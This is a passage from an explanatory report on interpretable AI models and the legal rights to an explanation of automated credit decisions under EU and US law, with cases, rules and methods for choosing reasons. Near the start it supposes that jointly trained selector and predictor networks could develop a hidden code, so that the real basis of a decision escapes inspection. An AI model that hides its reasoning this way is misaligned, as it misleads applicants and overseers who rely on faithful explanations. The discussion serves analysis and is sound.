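For text, developers can use a select-then-predict model. One network selects a few passages, and another makes the decision from those passages alone:

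z = select(x)

y = predict(z)

If the selector picks two sentences about missed payments from a loan file, the applicant knows that the deciding network saw only those sentences. But the selector read the whole file. If the developer trains both networks together to get the outcome right, the networks could develop a code. For example, the selector might pick a harmless sentence from page 1 for people it predicts will default and one from page 2 for everyone else. The deciding network would then rely on the selected sentence, but the reason for the decision would be somewhere else in the file.

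### Language models with most weights set to zero

OpenAI has tried to make the whole network easier to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained small language models on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero by keeping only the largest ones in each part of the network after each training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each unit had only a few connections to follow.

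The researchers gave the models 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, or set of connected parts, that could do the task while every other part of the model stayed at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

One task was to close a quotation with the right kind of quotation mark. The circuit for this task had 12 parts and nine connections. An early layer produced one signal that marked the opening quotation mark and another that was positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later layer found the opening mark and copied its type to the end. The circuit could do the task almost perfectly by itself, and the model did badly without it.

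Another circuit detected whether one list was inside another by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers predicted that a long list would dilute this average, and lengthening the list did make the full model fail. Their correct prediction is good evidence that they had understood part of the calculation.

Drori (2026), in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, reproduced the main result but showed that the search for small circuits can produce false explanations. He ran the search on a nonsense task, which was to follow a sentence about a man with "is" and one about a woman with "when". It found a circuit of about 30 parts that did this with over 95% accuracy. In other experiments, parts functioned differently in the circuit than in the full model. Drori had usually set the removed parts to zero rather than to their averages,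 and he suspects averages might have given more faithful circuits. He attributes these problems to the search method and draws no conclusion about whether training with few weights is worthwhile.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided that search by testing one weight at a time. They set the weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had another language model write a short rule describing those places. They then tested the rule on new text. About 15% of the remaining weights in OpenAI's model and 10% in another sparse model passed their strictest test, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary models. Most of the weights in the sparse models still had no reliable description.

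Gao, Rajaram and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, and think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. A researcher also needed about a day to work out each of the three circuits they studied closely. For more complicated behaviour, OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) reports partial explanations that still predict what the model does. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) found that researchers still struggled to keep these models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. However, *Sparse Transformer* (2026) finds that in a related design, which limits how many units are active at once, a moderately wider network can make up for the loss in performance.

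### Named concepts in a larger language model

Guide Labs, an AI company, put a concept stage near the end of a language model with 8 billion weights, which it announced in *Steerling-8B* (2026). The model calculates a score for every possible word fragment from its final internal state. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe how they made that state a sum of contributions from known concepts, unknown concepts and a remainder. The score for a fragment therefore splits exactly:

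score = known concepts + unknown concepts + remainder

Suppose the model's score for "refuse" is 4, of which known concepts contribute 2.5, unknown concepts 1 and the remainder 0.5. The lender could tell the applicant which known concepts made up the 2.5, but couldn't name what made up the other 1.5. Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* therefore overstates the model's interpretability when it says that the design "forces every prediction through human-interpretable concepts". And if "financial risk" is one of the known concepts, the applicant still can't tell what in her file activated it, because the layers before the concept stage are those of an ordinary language model. The developers offer a separate method for attributing a concept's activation to the input.

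The accuracy results are encouraging. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. That comparison mixes the effect of the concepts with the effect of less training, so Madsen, Ismail and colleagues also trained smaller models with and without the concept stage. Across a thousandfold range of computing power, the concept stage caused a small drop in performance that stayed the same as the models grew. But they also had to create a list of over 33,000 concepts and build an automatic system that labelled more than a trillion word fragments, which a bank is unlikely to do for itself.

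*The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) goes further and calls the trade-off between accuracy and readability "an artefact of model design". The team's own readable language models performed as well as equivalent opaque ones. The paper sets three conditions: the model's concepts must mean what the user thinks they mean, the output must depend only on those concepts, and the way they combine must be simple enough for the user to follow. The bird models show how hard it is to meet the first two. Steerling-8B falls short of the second by design, and thousands of small contributions to one word could easily violate the third.

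### Taking the decision away from the language model

Leonelli proposes using a language model only to find evidence and leaving the decision to a Bayesian network. A Bayesian network is a diagram of conditions and their connections, with a stated probability for each condition given the ones that lead to it. Experts draw it up before any cases arrive. In his example, the language model reads the file of an imaginary applicant for a state benefit.

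| Condition | What the language model found | Probability in the network |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployed | Yes | 91% |
| No regular income | Unclear at first, then yes | 83% |
| Resident | Yes | 97% |
| Contributions paid | 18 months | 88% |
| Eligible for the benefit | – | 87% |

The first reading suggested that the applicant was unemployed but might have a regular income. The network flagged this as an unlikely combination, and the language model rechecked the evidence about her income. If she disagrees with the result, she can challenge a particular line, such as the record of her contributions.

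The network treats the language model's findings as evidence that may be wrong. Suppose it starts with a 20% chance that an unemployed applicant has a regular income. The language model then reports signs of one, and such a report is four times as likely if she has a regular income as if she doesn't. The odds rise from 1:4 to 1:1, so the probability becomes 50% rather than 100%.

Leonelli presents this as a research programme, and nobody has yet solved how to get from the text to the network. A language model's confidence in its words is not the kind of probability the network needs, and the same phrase can mean different things in different files. Experts also have to agree on the diagram and update it when the rules change. If the language model repeatedly misses the relevant sentence in people's files, the network can produce a consistent record of a wrong decision. The applicant would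 at least see what the system had recorded about her contributions, and could send in the missing proof.

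## The right to an explanation in European law

In the European Union, a lender often has to disclose the reasons for its decisions. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. It gives people rights against "controllers", the organisations that decide why and how to use their personal data. Newer laws on consumer credit and AI add rights to an explanation that cover other decisions and sometimes bind other companies.

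### What the GDPR contains

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A controller may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it or if the person explicitly consents. When the controller relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person have a human intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision, but the article doesn't mention explanations.

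Under Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a person can ask a data controller whether it makes automated decisions about her covered by Article 22. If it does, she can get "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and expected consequences for her. Articles 13 and 14 require controllers to give people the same information without being asked.

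The word "explanation" appears only in Recital 71. EU laws open with numbered recitals that give the reasons for the law. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but a recital can't create a duty by itself. Recital 71 gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example, then lists the safeguards a person should have, including the right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached".

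Lawyers and computer scientists began arguing about these passages before the law applied. In *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"* (2016), Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman predicted that people would in effect be able to demand an explanation of an algorithm's decision about them. They thought an adequate explanation would have to show at least how the inputs relate to the prediction.

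Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi disagreed in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017). The European Parliament had wanted to put a right to an explanation in the binding text, but the final version left it in a recital, which looks deliberate. They also argued that Article 15 uses the same words as Article 13, which applies when a controller collects someone's data. No decision has been made at that point, so "the logic involved" can only mean how the system works in general. On this reading, our applicant would have no right to an individual explanation.

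Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017) that the binding text was enough to establish a right to explanation. They argued that the information has to be meaningful to the person receiving it, usually not a programmer, and has to help that person use other rights, such as contesting the decision. They also doubted that anyone could separate a system's general logic from an individual result, since a person who knows the rules and inputs can work out the output, though this holds only for small models such as scorecards.

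### When a score is the decision

None of this helps an applicant if the company that ran the model can say that somebody else made the decision. SCHUFA tried this defence in the case that led to *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice.

A lender had refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the bureau to give her the data it held on her and to erase some entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but it cited trade secrecy and wouldn't disclose the factors or their weights. It added that its customers made the actual decisions. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse declined to intervene, so OQ went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the CJEU whether calculating a score could itself be an automated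 decision.

Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, a computer alone produced it, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. The CJEU read "decision" broadly enough to include a calculated probability that someone will repay. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automatic. As for the effects, the Wiesbaden court had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. The CJEU concluded that a score is itself a decision if it plays a "determining role" in whether a person gets credit.

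Otherwise, the applicant could have been left unable to get an explanation from anyone. SCHUFA would not have had to explain its logic, because it hadn't decided anything. The bank might have had to, but it generally wouldn't have the information needed to do so.

Whether a credit score counts as a decision depends on how closely lenders follow it (Verfassungsblog, 2023). If banks refuse 97 of every 100 applicants with a low score, the score is clearly a decision. If they refuse 60 and approve the rest after looking at their files, it may not be. The Court set no threshold, and an applicant has no easy way to find out how closely her bank follows the score.

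The Court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it. A bureau whose scores count as decisions therefore needs one of the three exceptions even to calculate them. SCHUFA's best candidate for an exception was a German statute on scoring, but the Wiesbaden court had serious doubts about it, partly because the statute regulates how companies use scores and not how they produce them.

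### A phone contract for €10 a month

The CJEU addressed what an explanation must contain in a case about a mobile phone contract. A phone company in Austria refused to sign or extend a €10-a-month contract with a woman known as CK because the credit-assessment firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria had automatically calculated that she wasn't creditworthy enough.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the firm to explain its logic. As the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) recounts, the firm went to court, claimed that its method was a trade secret, and lost in October 2019. The firm had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", and the court found that she couldn't understand her score from this. The ruling was final, but when CK asked the city of Vienna to enforce it, the city decided that the firm had already done enough,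 although the firm had told her nothing more since.

The information the firm gave CK was also hard to reconcile with the actual assessment. It described her credit standing as very good, but the assessment had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month.

She sued again, and the Vienna court appointed an expert to determine what information she should receive. The expert listed four things: the personal data the firm had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data get the same value. So that she could check this information, the firm would also have to give her a list of scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The court worried that without such a check a company could provide false information. It referred the case to the CJEU, which ruled on 27 February 2025, more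 than five years after CK had won her earlier case.

### "Procedure and principles actually applied"

The CJEU reasoned that the information is meant to help someone facing an automated decision exercise her right to give her view and contest the decision. She can't fully do so unless she understands the reasons for it. Drawing also on Recital 71, the Court therefore read Article 15(1)(h) as "a genuine right to an explanation" of both how the mechanism works and the result it produced.

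The Court's position is much closer to that of Selbst and Powles than to that of Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, because the Court found the right in a binding article and used the recital only to interpret it. But the Court didn't answer the argument from timing. It treated Articles 13, 14 and 15 as parts of a whole without showing how a controller could explain a decision before making it. The natural solution is that the same words require general information when the controller collects the data and an individual explanation once it has made a decision.

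The controller has to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data to get the result. The Court arrived at this phrase by comparing translations of the law, all of which are equally binding. Where the English text has "logic", the Czech has a word for procedure and the Polish a word for principles. The translations of "meaningful" also vary, with the Dutch and Portuguese closer to "useful". The Court held that these different meanings complement each other.

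The explanation must also be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. Much of the expert's list would therefore not qualify as an explanation, and a bank couldn't comply by publishing all the weights in its neural network. The judgment doesn't prohibit formulas, though. A lender with a short scorecard could put the whole calculation in a letter, and most people could follow it.

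The Court then suggested a simpler explanation for a credit profile like CK's. The Vienna court could find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell her how far different data would have led to a different result. This is very close to the counterfactual explanations that Wachter and other colleagues had proposed in 2017.

Under the formula with the extra penalty, our applicant's letter might read: "We used your income, your debt ratio and your missed payments. We would have approved you with an income of €40,000, a debt ratio of 28% or no missed payments." Every statement in it is true, and she could understand it in a minute.

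But the letter leaves out the rule that deducts 20 points for having both high debts and missed payments, which is surely one of the principles the lender applied. It is unclear whether the lender would have to include this rule. The Court made its suggestion about how transparent and intelligible such information is, and left the decision to the Vienna court. It didn't say that a few counterfactuals can always replace a description of the principles. A careful lender would add one sentence about the deduction.

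The words "actually applied" matter most for this subject because they require the explanation to be faithful. The Court held that if Dun & Bradstreet's real assessment of CK differed from the one it had described to her, the company had to explain how it had reached the real one. An explanation such as "equal weighting" doesn't satisfy Article 15 if it describes a different calculation, however plausible it sounds.

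### Trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that it couldn't say more without revealing its method. Under the CJEU's ruling, a company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court. That authority or court then weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the applicant may see.

The same procedure applies to information about other people, such as the list of scores that the Vienna expert wanted. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would compromise a business secret. The Court ruled this out because the weighing has to happen case by case, and it repeated that the outcome should not be a refusal to provide any information at all.

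This partly addresses the Vienna court's worry about false explanations. CK can check whether the firm has her date of birth right, but she can't check a secret formula. An authority that has the formula can enter her data and see whether it gets her score. Its staff have a duty of professional secrecy, so the firm's competitors wouldn't learn the formula. But somebody has to complain first, and most people who receive a convincing letter won't complain.

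### If the company can't explain its model

Under the judgment, the complexity of the operations doesn't relieve the controller of its duty to explain a decision. A company that says it doesn't know why its model refused someone is therefore admitting that it is breaking the law.

Almost any company that can run its own model can meet the minimum requirement. It has to tell the applicant, in terms they can understand, which personal data it used. It can find out what other data would have led to approval by changing the details in the application and running the model again. Neither task requires understanding the model's weights.

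It is harder to describe the "principles" of a large neural network, which may have none that anyone could state in a sentence. The Court didn't say how accurate a simplified description has to be or how to test its faithfulness. But it reasoned that the explanation exists so that the applicant can contest the decision, which suggests using comprehensiveness, one of the measures that Shanklin and colleagues compare.

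By this standard, a lender takes a risk if it sends an applicant LIME's output or a language model's self-report without testing it first. The lender might be describing principles it hadn't applied, as the Vienna court suspected of Dun & Bradstreet. If a language model reads a whole folder of bank statements, it is also hard to say which of the applicant's data it used. A list of every document would be accurate but wouldn't tell her much, so the lender would have to test whether individual facts affected the decision.

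A company could try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign off each decision. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) describes the test as whether there is "meaningful human involvement", and links automated decisions under Article 22 to an €825 million fine for Uber. The SCHUFA judgment concerned a bureau and a separate bank, but its reasoning seems to apply within one company too. If the employee refuses nearly everyone with a low score, the score still determines the outcome.

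### Consumer loans

For loans, the EU has since removed most of the incentive to add such an employee. Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive (Directive 2023/2225) applies whenever a creditworthiness assessment *involves* automated processing of personal data, even if a person makes the final decision. Member states have had to apply national laws implementing the directive since 20 November 2026.

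The consumer can demand that the lender give her a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, which must include the logic and risks of the automated processing, and its significance and effects on the decision. She can also give her point of view and ask the lender to review both the assessment and the decision. The lender must tell her about these rights.

The directive generally covers consumer loans of up to €100,000 and excludes mortgages. Our applicant would be covered even if a loan officer had spent an hour reviewing her file. She would also have a right to an explanation of the assessment if the lender had approved her loan, which might be useful if she thought the interest rate was too high.

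However, the directive places the duty on the lender, which may have bought the score from a bureau and know little about it. The CJEU described a related gap in the SCHUFA case. A lender can explain that it refuses anyone below a certain score, but only the bureau can explain how it arrived at the score. Unless the lender's contract with the bureau gives it that information, the applicant may have to write to both, using the directive against the lender and Article 15 of the GDPR against the bureau.

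### The AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, covers more than credit decisions. Article 86 concerns decisions that a "deployer" (an organisation that uses an AI system) bases on output from a high-risk system. Annex III to the Act lists the relevant uses, including assessing creditworthiness, selecting job applicants, grading students and deciding who gets public benefits. Article 86 excludes one listed category, systems that help to run critical infrastructure such as power grids.

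The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. As with the credit directive, this right applies whether or not a human took part in the decision.

This right is broader than the GDPR's, but the explanation it requires may be shallower. An employer might answer that the software ranked the applicant 212th out of 300, that a recruiter read the top 50 applications, and that her rank was the main element of the decision. That would explain the system's role but not why the software ranked her so low. Whether such an explanation is "meaningful" is debatable, but unlike the GDPR and the credit directive, the article doesn't mention the system's logic. It also applies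 only where other EU law doesn't already provide the right.

| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Credit directive, Article 18(8) | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owes the explanation | The controller, including a credit bureau if its score largely determines the outcome | The lender | The organisation that uses the AI system |
| Who can ask for it | Anyone whose data the controller uses for such a decision | Consumers applying for credit | Anyone who considers that the decision harms her health, safety or fundamental rights |
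| Which decisions | Fully automated ones with significant effects, in any field | Assessments of creditworthiness that involve automated processing | Significant decisions based on a high-risk system from Annex III, except critical infrastructure |
| What it must cover | The procedure and principles actually applied, and the consequences | The logic, risks, significance and effects of the processing | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |

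The software eliminated the job applicant in 212th place before any recruiter saw her application, so the GDPR probably gives her a right to know the logic behind her rank. A rival in 40th place, whom the recruiter read about and then rejected, would normally have to rely on the AI Act. The credit directive doesn't help either applicant, and it wouldn't have helped CK, because an ordinary phone contract isn't a loan.

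### Does Article 86 apply yet?

Article 86 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. Shortly before that date, the EU changed the Act's timetable with an amending law, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026). The law postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the strict duties for high-risk systems, until 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. Kowalski (2026), a lawyer, calls the delay to these duties the law's "headline act". Article 86 is in a different chapter, and the omnibus doesn't amend it or give it a new date, so formally it has applied since 2 August.

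One reason to doubt that anyone can use Article 86 is that Article 6, which classifies the uses in Annex III as high-risk, is in Section 1 and so doesn't apply until December 2027. A lender could argue that until then no system is legally high-risk, so Article 86 has nothing to apply to. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers to systems "listed in Annex III", and that the list already exists. She could add that the lawmakers chose which sections to delay and could have included Article 86.

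The other obstacle looks more serious. Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already in service before the Chapter III date only if the systems' designs change significantly from that date on. For Annex III systems, that date seems to be 2 December 2027, in which case the provision covers every such system in use today. A private lender that introduced its model in 2026 and never significantly redesigned it could still refuse a request for an explanation under Article 86 in 2029. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the designs don't change.

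An applicant refused a loan in December 2026 can cite Article 86, but she would be unwise to rely on it alone. The GDPR and the credit directive give her a stronger claim to an explanation. A job applicant rejected by a recruiter who used software to help decide has no such alternative and would have to argue both points.

### The proposed change to Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a separate digital omnibus that would rewrite Article 22 of the GDPR. Companies could then rely on the contract exception for an automated decision even if a human could have made it. At present, a loan applicant can argue that full automation isn't "necessary" for the contract, because banks made loans before they had computers. The change would remove that argument, but she would keep her rights to human intervention and to contest the decision.

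The proposal also affects the right to information. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) describes a new exemption from the duty to inform people when collecting their data, but it wouldn't cover controllers that make automated decisions. According to the firm, the Commission also wants companies to be able to refuse requests from people who exploit their GDPR rights for purposes other than protecting their data. A lender might try to refuse a request on this ground if the applicant mainly wants her loan. She would have a good answer, since the CJEU has held that the main purpose of Article 15(1)(h) is to help people contest automated decisions.

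The member states' governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, seemed reluctant to change Article 22. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, found that an early Council compromise appeared to have dropped the proposed amendment. The Council settled its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 and announced it in *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that talks on the final text can start once the European Parliament has its own position. The amendment could still return in those talks. Until the two institutions adopt a final text, the present Article 22 remains in force, along with the right to an explanation that the Court found in Article 15.

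## Reasons for refusal in American law

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses someone credit must give them specific reasons, whether it relied on a loan officer, a scorecard or a neural network. Congress added this duty in 1976. According to Shanklin and colleagues, legislators expected lenders to discriminate less if they had to explain their refusals. They also wanted applicants to learn where they had fallen short and to spot mistakes.

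### What the notice must contain

Regulation B, the federal rule that implements the Act, gives a lender 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. The CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* requires the adverse action notice either to state the specific principal reasons for the refusal or to tell the applicant that she has 60 days to ask for them. The lender can't just write that she failed to reach the qualifying score or didn't meet its internal standards.

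The official commentary on the rule adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored, and must not leave out a principal one. For example, a lender can't cite old defaults if its model lowered the applicant's score because of her postcode.

The notice can still be very short, because the lender needn't explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. In the commentary's example, the lender can write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. Our applicant's notice might contain only the words "debt ratio" and "missed payments". Unlike in the European letter, the lender wouldn't have to tell her that a debt ratio of 28% would have been enough.

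The lender also can't simply pass on a credit bureau's reasons. The Fair Credit Reporting Act, a separate law, requires a lender that used a credit score to disclose it, along with up to four factors that lowered it (five if credit inquiries are among them). The CFPB treats this as an addition to the duty to give reasons for the refusal. If a lender refuses someone because her credit report shows unpaid debts, it has to give the unpaid debts as the reason.

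PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) also notes that a borrower's rights after a lender reviews her rental history depend on how the lender obtained it. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires an extra disclosure if the information came from somewhere other than the applicant or the lender's own files. The Federal Reserve warned that rent and employment records can act as proxies for unfair lending. A notice could faithfully name "rental history" without revealing that the history stood in for race.

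### Why the rule suits scorecards

The commentary's two methods for choosing reasons compare the applicant's score on each factor with an average, which requires each factor to have its own score. A scorecard gives each factor a score, so the lender can rank the differences.

The 20-point penalty for combining high debts with missed payments already breaks this assumption. It belongs to neither factor alone, so the lender has no separate debt score to compare with an average. In a neural network, every input might interact with every other. The commentary allows any other method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of the two it describes, but a lender can't run either of those two on such a model for comparison until it decides how to divide the joint effects. The commentary gives no rule for dividing them.

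The commentary covers decisions made in stages. If an applicant fails the scoring stage, the lender must draw its reasons from the scored factors. If she passes it and a loan officer then refuses her, the reasons must come from what the officer reviewed. If her score is borderline and the officer decides, they must come from both. A language model that reads a folder of letters and recommends a refusal doesn't fit neatly into any of these cases. The general duty of accuracy would still apply, so the lender would have to find out what in the folder had influenced the recommendation.

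### The CFPB's withdrawn guidance

The CFPB addressed opaque models in two circulars. In Circular 2022-03, it took the position that a lender can't excuse missing or vague reasons by claiming that its algorithm is too complex to understand. Circular 2023-03 dealt with the checklist of common reasons on the CFPB's sample forms. A lender that refused someone because of her profession, for example, probably couldn't tick "insufficient income", even if it thought her profession limited her future earnings.

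The CFPB withdrew both on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. Its notice in the Federal Register (2025) describes the withdrawal as "not necessarily final" and gives three grounds. The bureau now wants to issue guidance only when it is necessary and reduces the burden on companies, it is cutting back enforcement, and it doesn't think anyone's reliance on non-binding documents justifies keeping them.

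The National Consumer Law Center's summary, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), says that the notice doesn't question the content of any of the documents. This slightly overstates the point, because the notice says that many of them went beyond the statutes, though it doesn't include either circular on refusals among its examples.

The withdrawal left the duty in place. The Federal Reserve Board (2011), which was responsible for Regulation B before the CFPB, traced the duty to section 701(d) of the Act, which only Congress can change. Regulation B and its commentary also still require specific and accurate reasons. But the CFPB is now less likely to act against a lender that sends vague ones. In its notice, the CFPB points out that state authorities and the banking regulators have overlapping powers. An applicant can also sue the lender.

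A later rule did change Regulation B. The law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three changes that took effect on 21 July 2026. The rule narrows the ban on discouraging applicants, restricts credit programmes for disadvantaged groups, and abolishes the "effects test", which let people challenge a lending policy that harmed a protected group more than others, even if the lender hadn't intended to. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026) reports that the CFPB will no longer use statistical analyses of such effects under the Act.

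Shanklin and colleagues confirm that the rule did not change the notice requirements or the ban on deliberately treating people differently. Two organisations have sued to overturn the changes, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026). Refusal notices are a poor substitute for the effects test because an applicant sees only her own, and a reason such as "rental history" looks harmless until somebody compares thousands of decisions.

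### A bank's procedure for choosing reasons

Wells Fargo filed a patent application for a procedure that Nair and colleagues based on Baseline Shapley values. The lender groups related inputs into factors it can name in a refusal letter. It then divides the difference between the applicant's score and that of an approved reference applicant among those factors, and names the ones with the largest shares.

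The grouping matters because a notice has room for only about four reasons. One of the bank's simulated applicants had a predicted default risk of 85.8%. Without grouping, her top four reasons would have been the number of accounts she had paid late in the past year (31% of the gap), the amount she owed in late payments (29%), her short credit history (27%) and a second count of late accounts (17%). Three of these are the same reason, late payment. With grouping, late payments accounted for 76% of the gap and her credit history for 30%. The shares add up to more than 100% because other factors counted in her favour. But a lender can't group too broadly, because the law requires specific reasons and "credit record" would cover nearly everything in the model.

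If the number of reasons is fixed, choosing the factors with the largest shares also gives the notice with the highest average share per named factor. Suppose our applicant applies to an American lender that uses the formula with the extra penalty, in dollars instead of euros, and gives two reasons in each refusal letter. The table shows the average points per named factor, using the Shapley values already calculated for three reference applicants.

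| Reasons in the letter | Reference earns $30,000, debts 30%, no missed payments | Reference earns $30,000, debts 38%, no missed payments | Reference earns $22,000, debts 34%, one missed payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments and debt | **25** | 21 | **18** |
| Missed payments and income | 21 | **26** | 3 |
| Debt and income | 16 | 7 | 11 |

If the lender compares her with a reference applicant whose debt ratio is 30%, her letter lists missed payments and debt as the reasons for refusal. If the lender raises that reference ratio to 38%, income replaces debt in the letter, although neither she nor the model has changed. If the lender instead compares her with a reference applicant who only just passes, the letter lists debt again.

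Shanklin and colleagues show that this ranking is equivalent to a test of the notice. A tester changes a group of the applicant's factors, D, to the reference applicant's values and records how much her score rises. After doing this for different groups, the tester calculates

correlation( rise in score after changing D, share of the named factors that are in D )

A notice rates well if the applicant's score tends to rise more when D contains more of the factors the notice names. With three factors, there are six possible groups, excluding the empty and full ones, and each counts equally. For the reference applicant with the 30% debt ratio, the correlation is 0.81 for "missed payments and debt", 0.47 for "missed payments and income" and 0.04 for "debt and income". This order necessarily matches the one in the table.

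### Which choices the law settles

The bank's procedure assumes that the principal reasons for a refusal are the factors with the largest shares of the gap between the applicant and one reference applicant. Shanklin and colleagues find some legal support for choosing a reference close to the approval line, since one of the commentary's methods uses people at or slightly above the passing score. Nair and colleagues' procedure allows this, but their illustration used a much stronger applicant as the reference, with a default risk of 1.6% when the approval limit was 25%.

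The support is fairly weak, though, because the commentary allows lenders to use the average of all applicants instead, many of whom the lender may have refused.

A lender that compares refused applicants only with people who barely passed must still choose which of those people to use. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* tests the effect of this choice on simulated credit files. The researchers compared each refused applicant first with 50 people drawn at random from those just inside the approval line, then with the 50 in that group whom the model treated as most similar to the applicant. The main reason for refusal changed for 32% of applicants. Replacing the trained model with the true risk formula, which the researchers had written themselves, changed the main reason for only about 7%.

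In one case, chosen because the shift was unusually large, the applicant had a seriously late account and was using 53% of her credit limit. The random group also used 53% on average, but only about half of them had paid anything late, so the comparison with them made late payment the main reason for her refusal. Everyone in the similar group had paid late, but they used only 27% of their limits on average, so the comparison with them made her use of credit the main reason. Both groups had only just passed, and the commentary gives no grounds for preferring either.

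The law also leaves open how to divide joint effects. Because a notice doesn't have to quantify its reasons, the commentary doesn't determine how much of our applicant's 20-point penalty is due to her debts. Shanklin and colleagues' earlier example showed that splitting a joint effect can keep both factors off a two-reason notice. A lender could avoid that in their example by listing all four factors, but this wouldn't work for a model with twenty.

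Nair and colleagues don't think their procedure is enough by itself. They also want lenders to restrict the model so that, for example, more missed payments can never lower the predicted risk. Restricting six of the ten inputs in this way didn't make their neural network less accurate. Given one borrower who defaulted and one who didn't, the restricted network rated the defaulter as riskier 79.7% of the time, compared with 78.7% for an unrestricted network.

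They also object to models whose output jumps, as our lender's does when a debt ratio passes 35%, because two almost identical people can get different decisions. Many traditional scorecards also fail that standard, since they sort incomes and debts into bands.

### Colorado from January 2027

Colorado's SB 26-189 takes effect on 1 January 2027. It replaces the state's AI Act of 2024, which never took effect. According to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026), the new law requires a bank to clearly disclose that it uses AI in decisions affecting customers, show a customer all the data the AI used to refuse her a loan or a new account, and give her a way to correct mistakes.

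Colorado's AI law applies to more than new loans. PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the state's Department of Law has adopted rules that expressly count loan servicing and debt collection as financial services. A borrower may therefore also have rights under the law if her lender uses AI to turn down her request for a payment plan.

The duties Crosman lists would help applicants find data errors that a federal notice may not reveal. For example, software might misread an applicant's salary of $42,000 as $4,200. A notice that gives "income" as the reason is accurate under Regulation B, but she might assume that she doesn't earn enough. If she can see the data, she'll notice the missing zero.

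The 2024 Act would also have required companies to state the principal reasons for an adverse decision. With an opaque model, the duty to disclose data is much easier to meet than the duty to give reasons, because a bank can show a customer her data without knowing how the model used them. If the model used a hundred pages of bank statements, she would receive all of them but would still depend on the federal notice for the reasons.

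### California's access right

The California Privacy Protection Agency's regulations on automated decisions come closer to European law. Businesses that already use automated systems for significant decisions must comply by 1 January 2027. These decisions include providing or refusing loans, housing, education, jobs and health care.

A person can ask the business why it used the system, what the outcome was and how the system's logic worked in her case. The answer must let her understand how the system processed her personal information to produce its output about her. The regulations make no exception for models that are too complex to explain.

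The rules have other limits. They apply only if the system replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A business can avoid them by having an employee who understands the output, considers it together with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. It may also withhold trade secrets, whereas in the EU an authority or a court has to weigh the company's interests against the applicant's.

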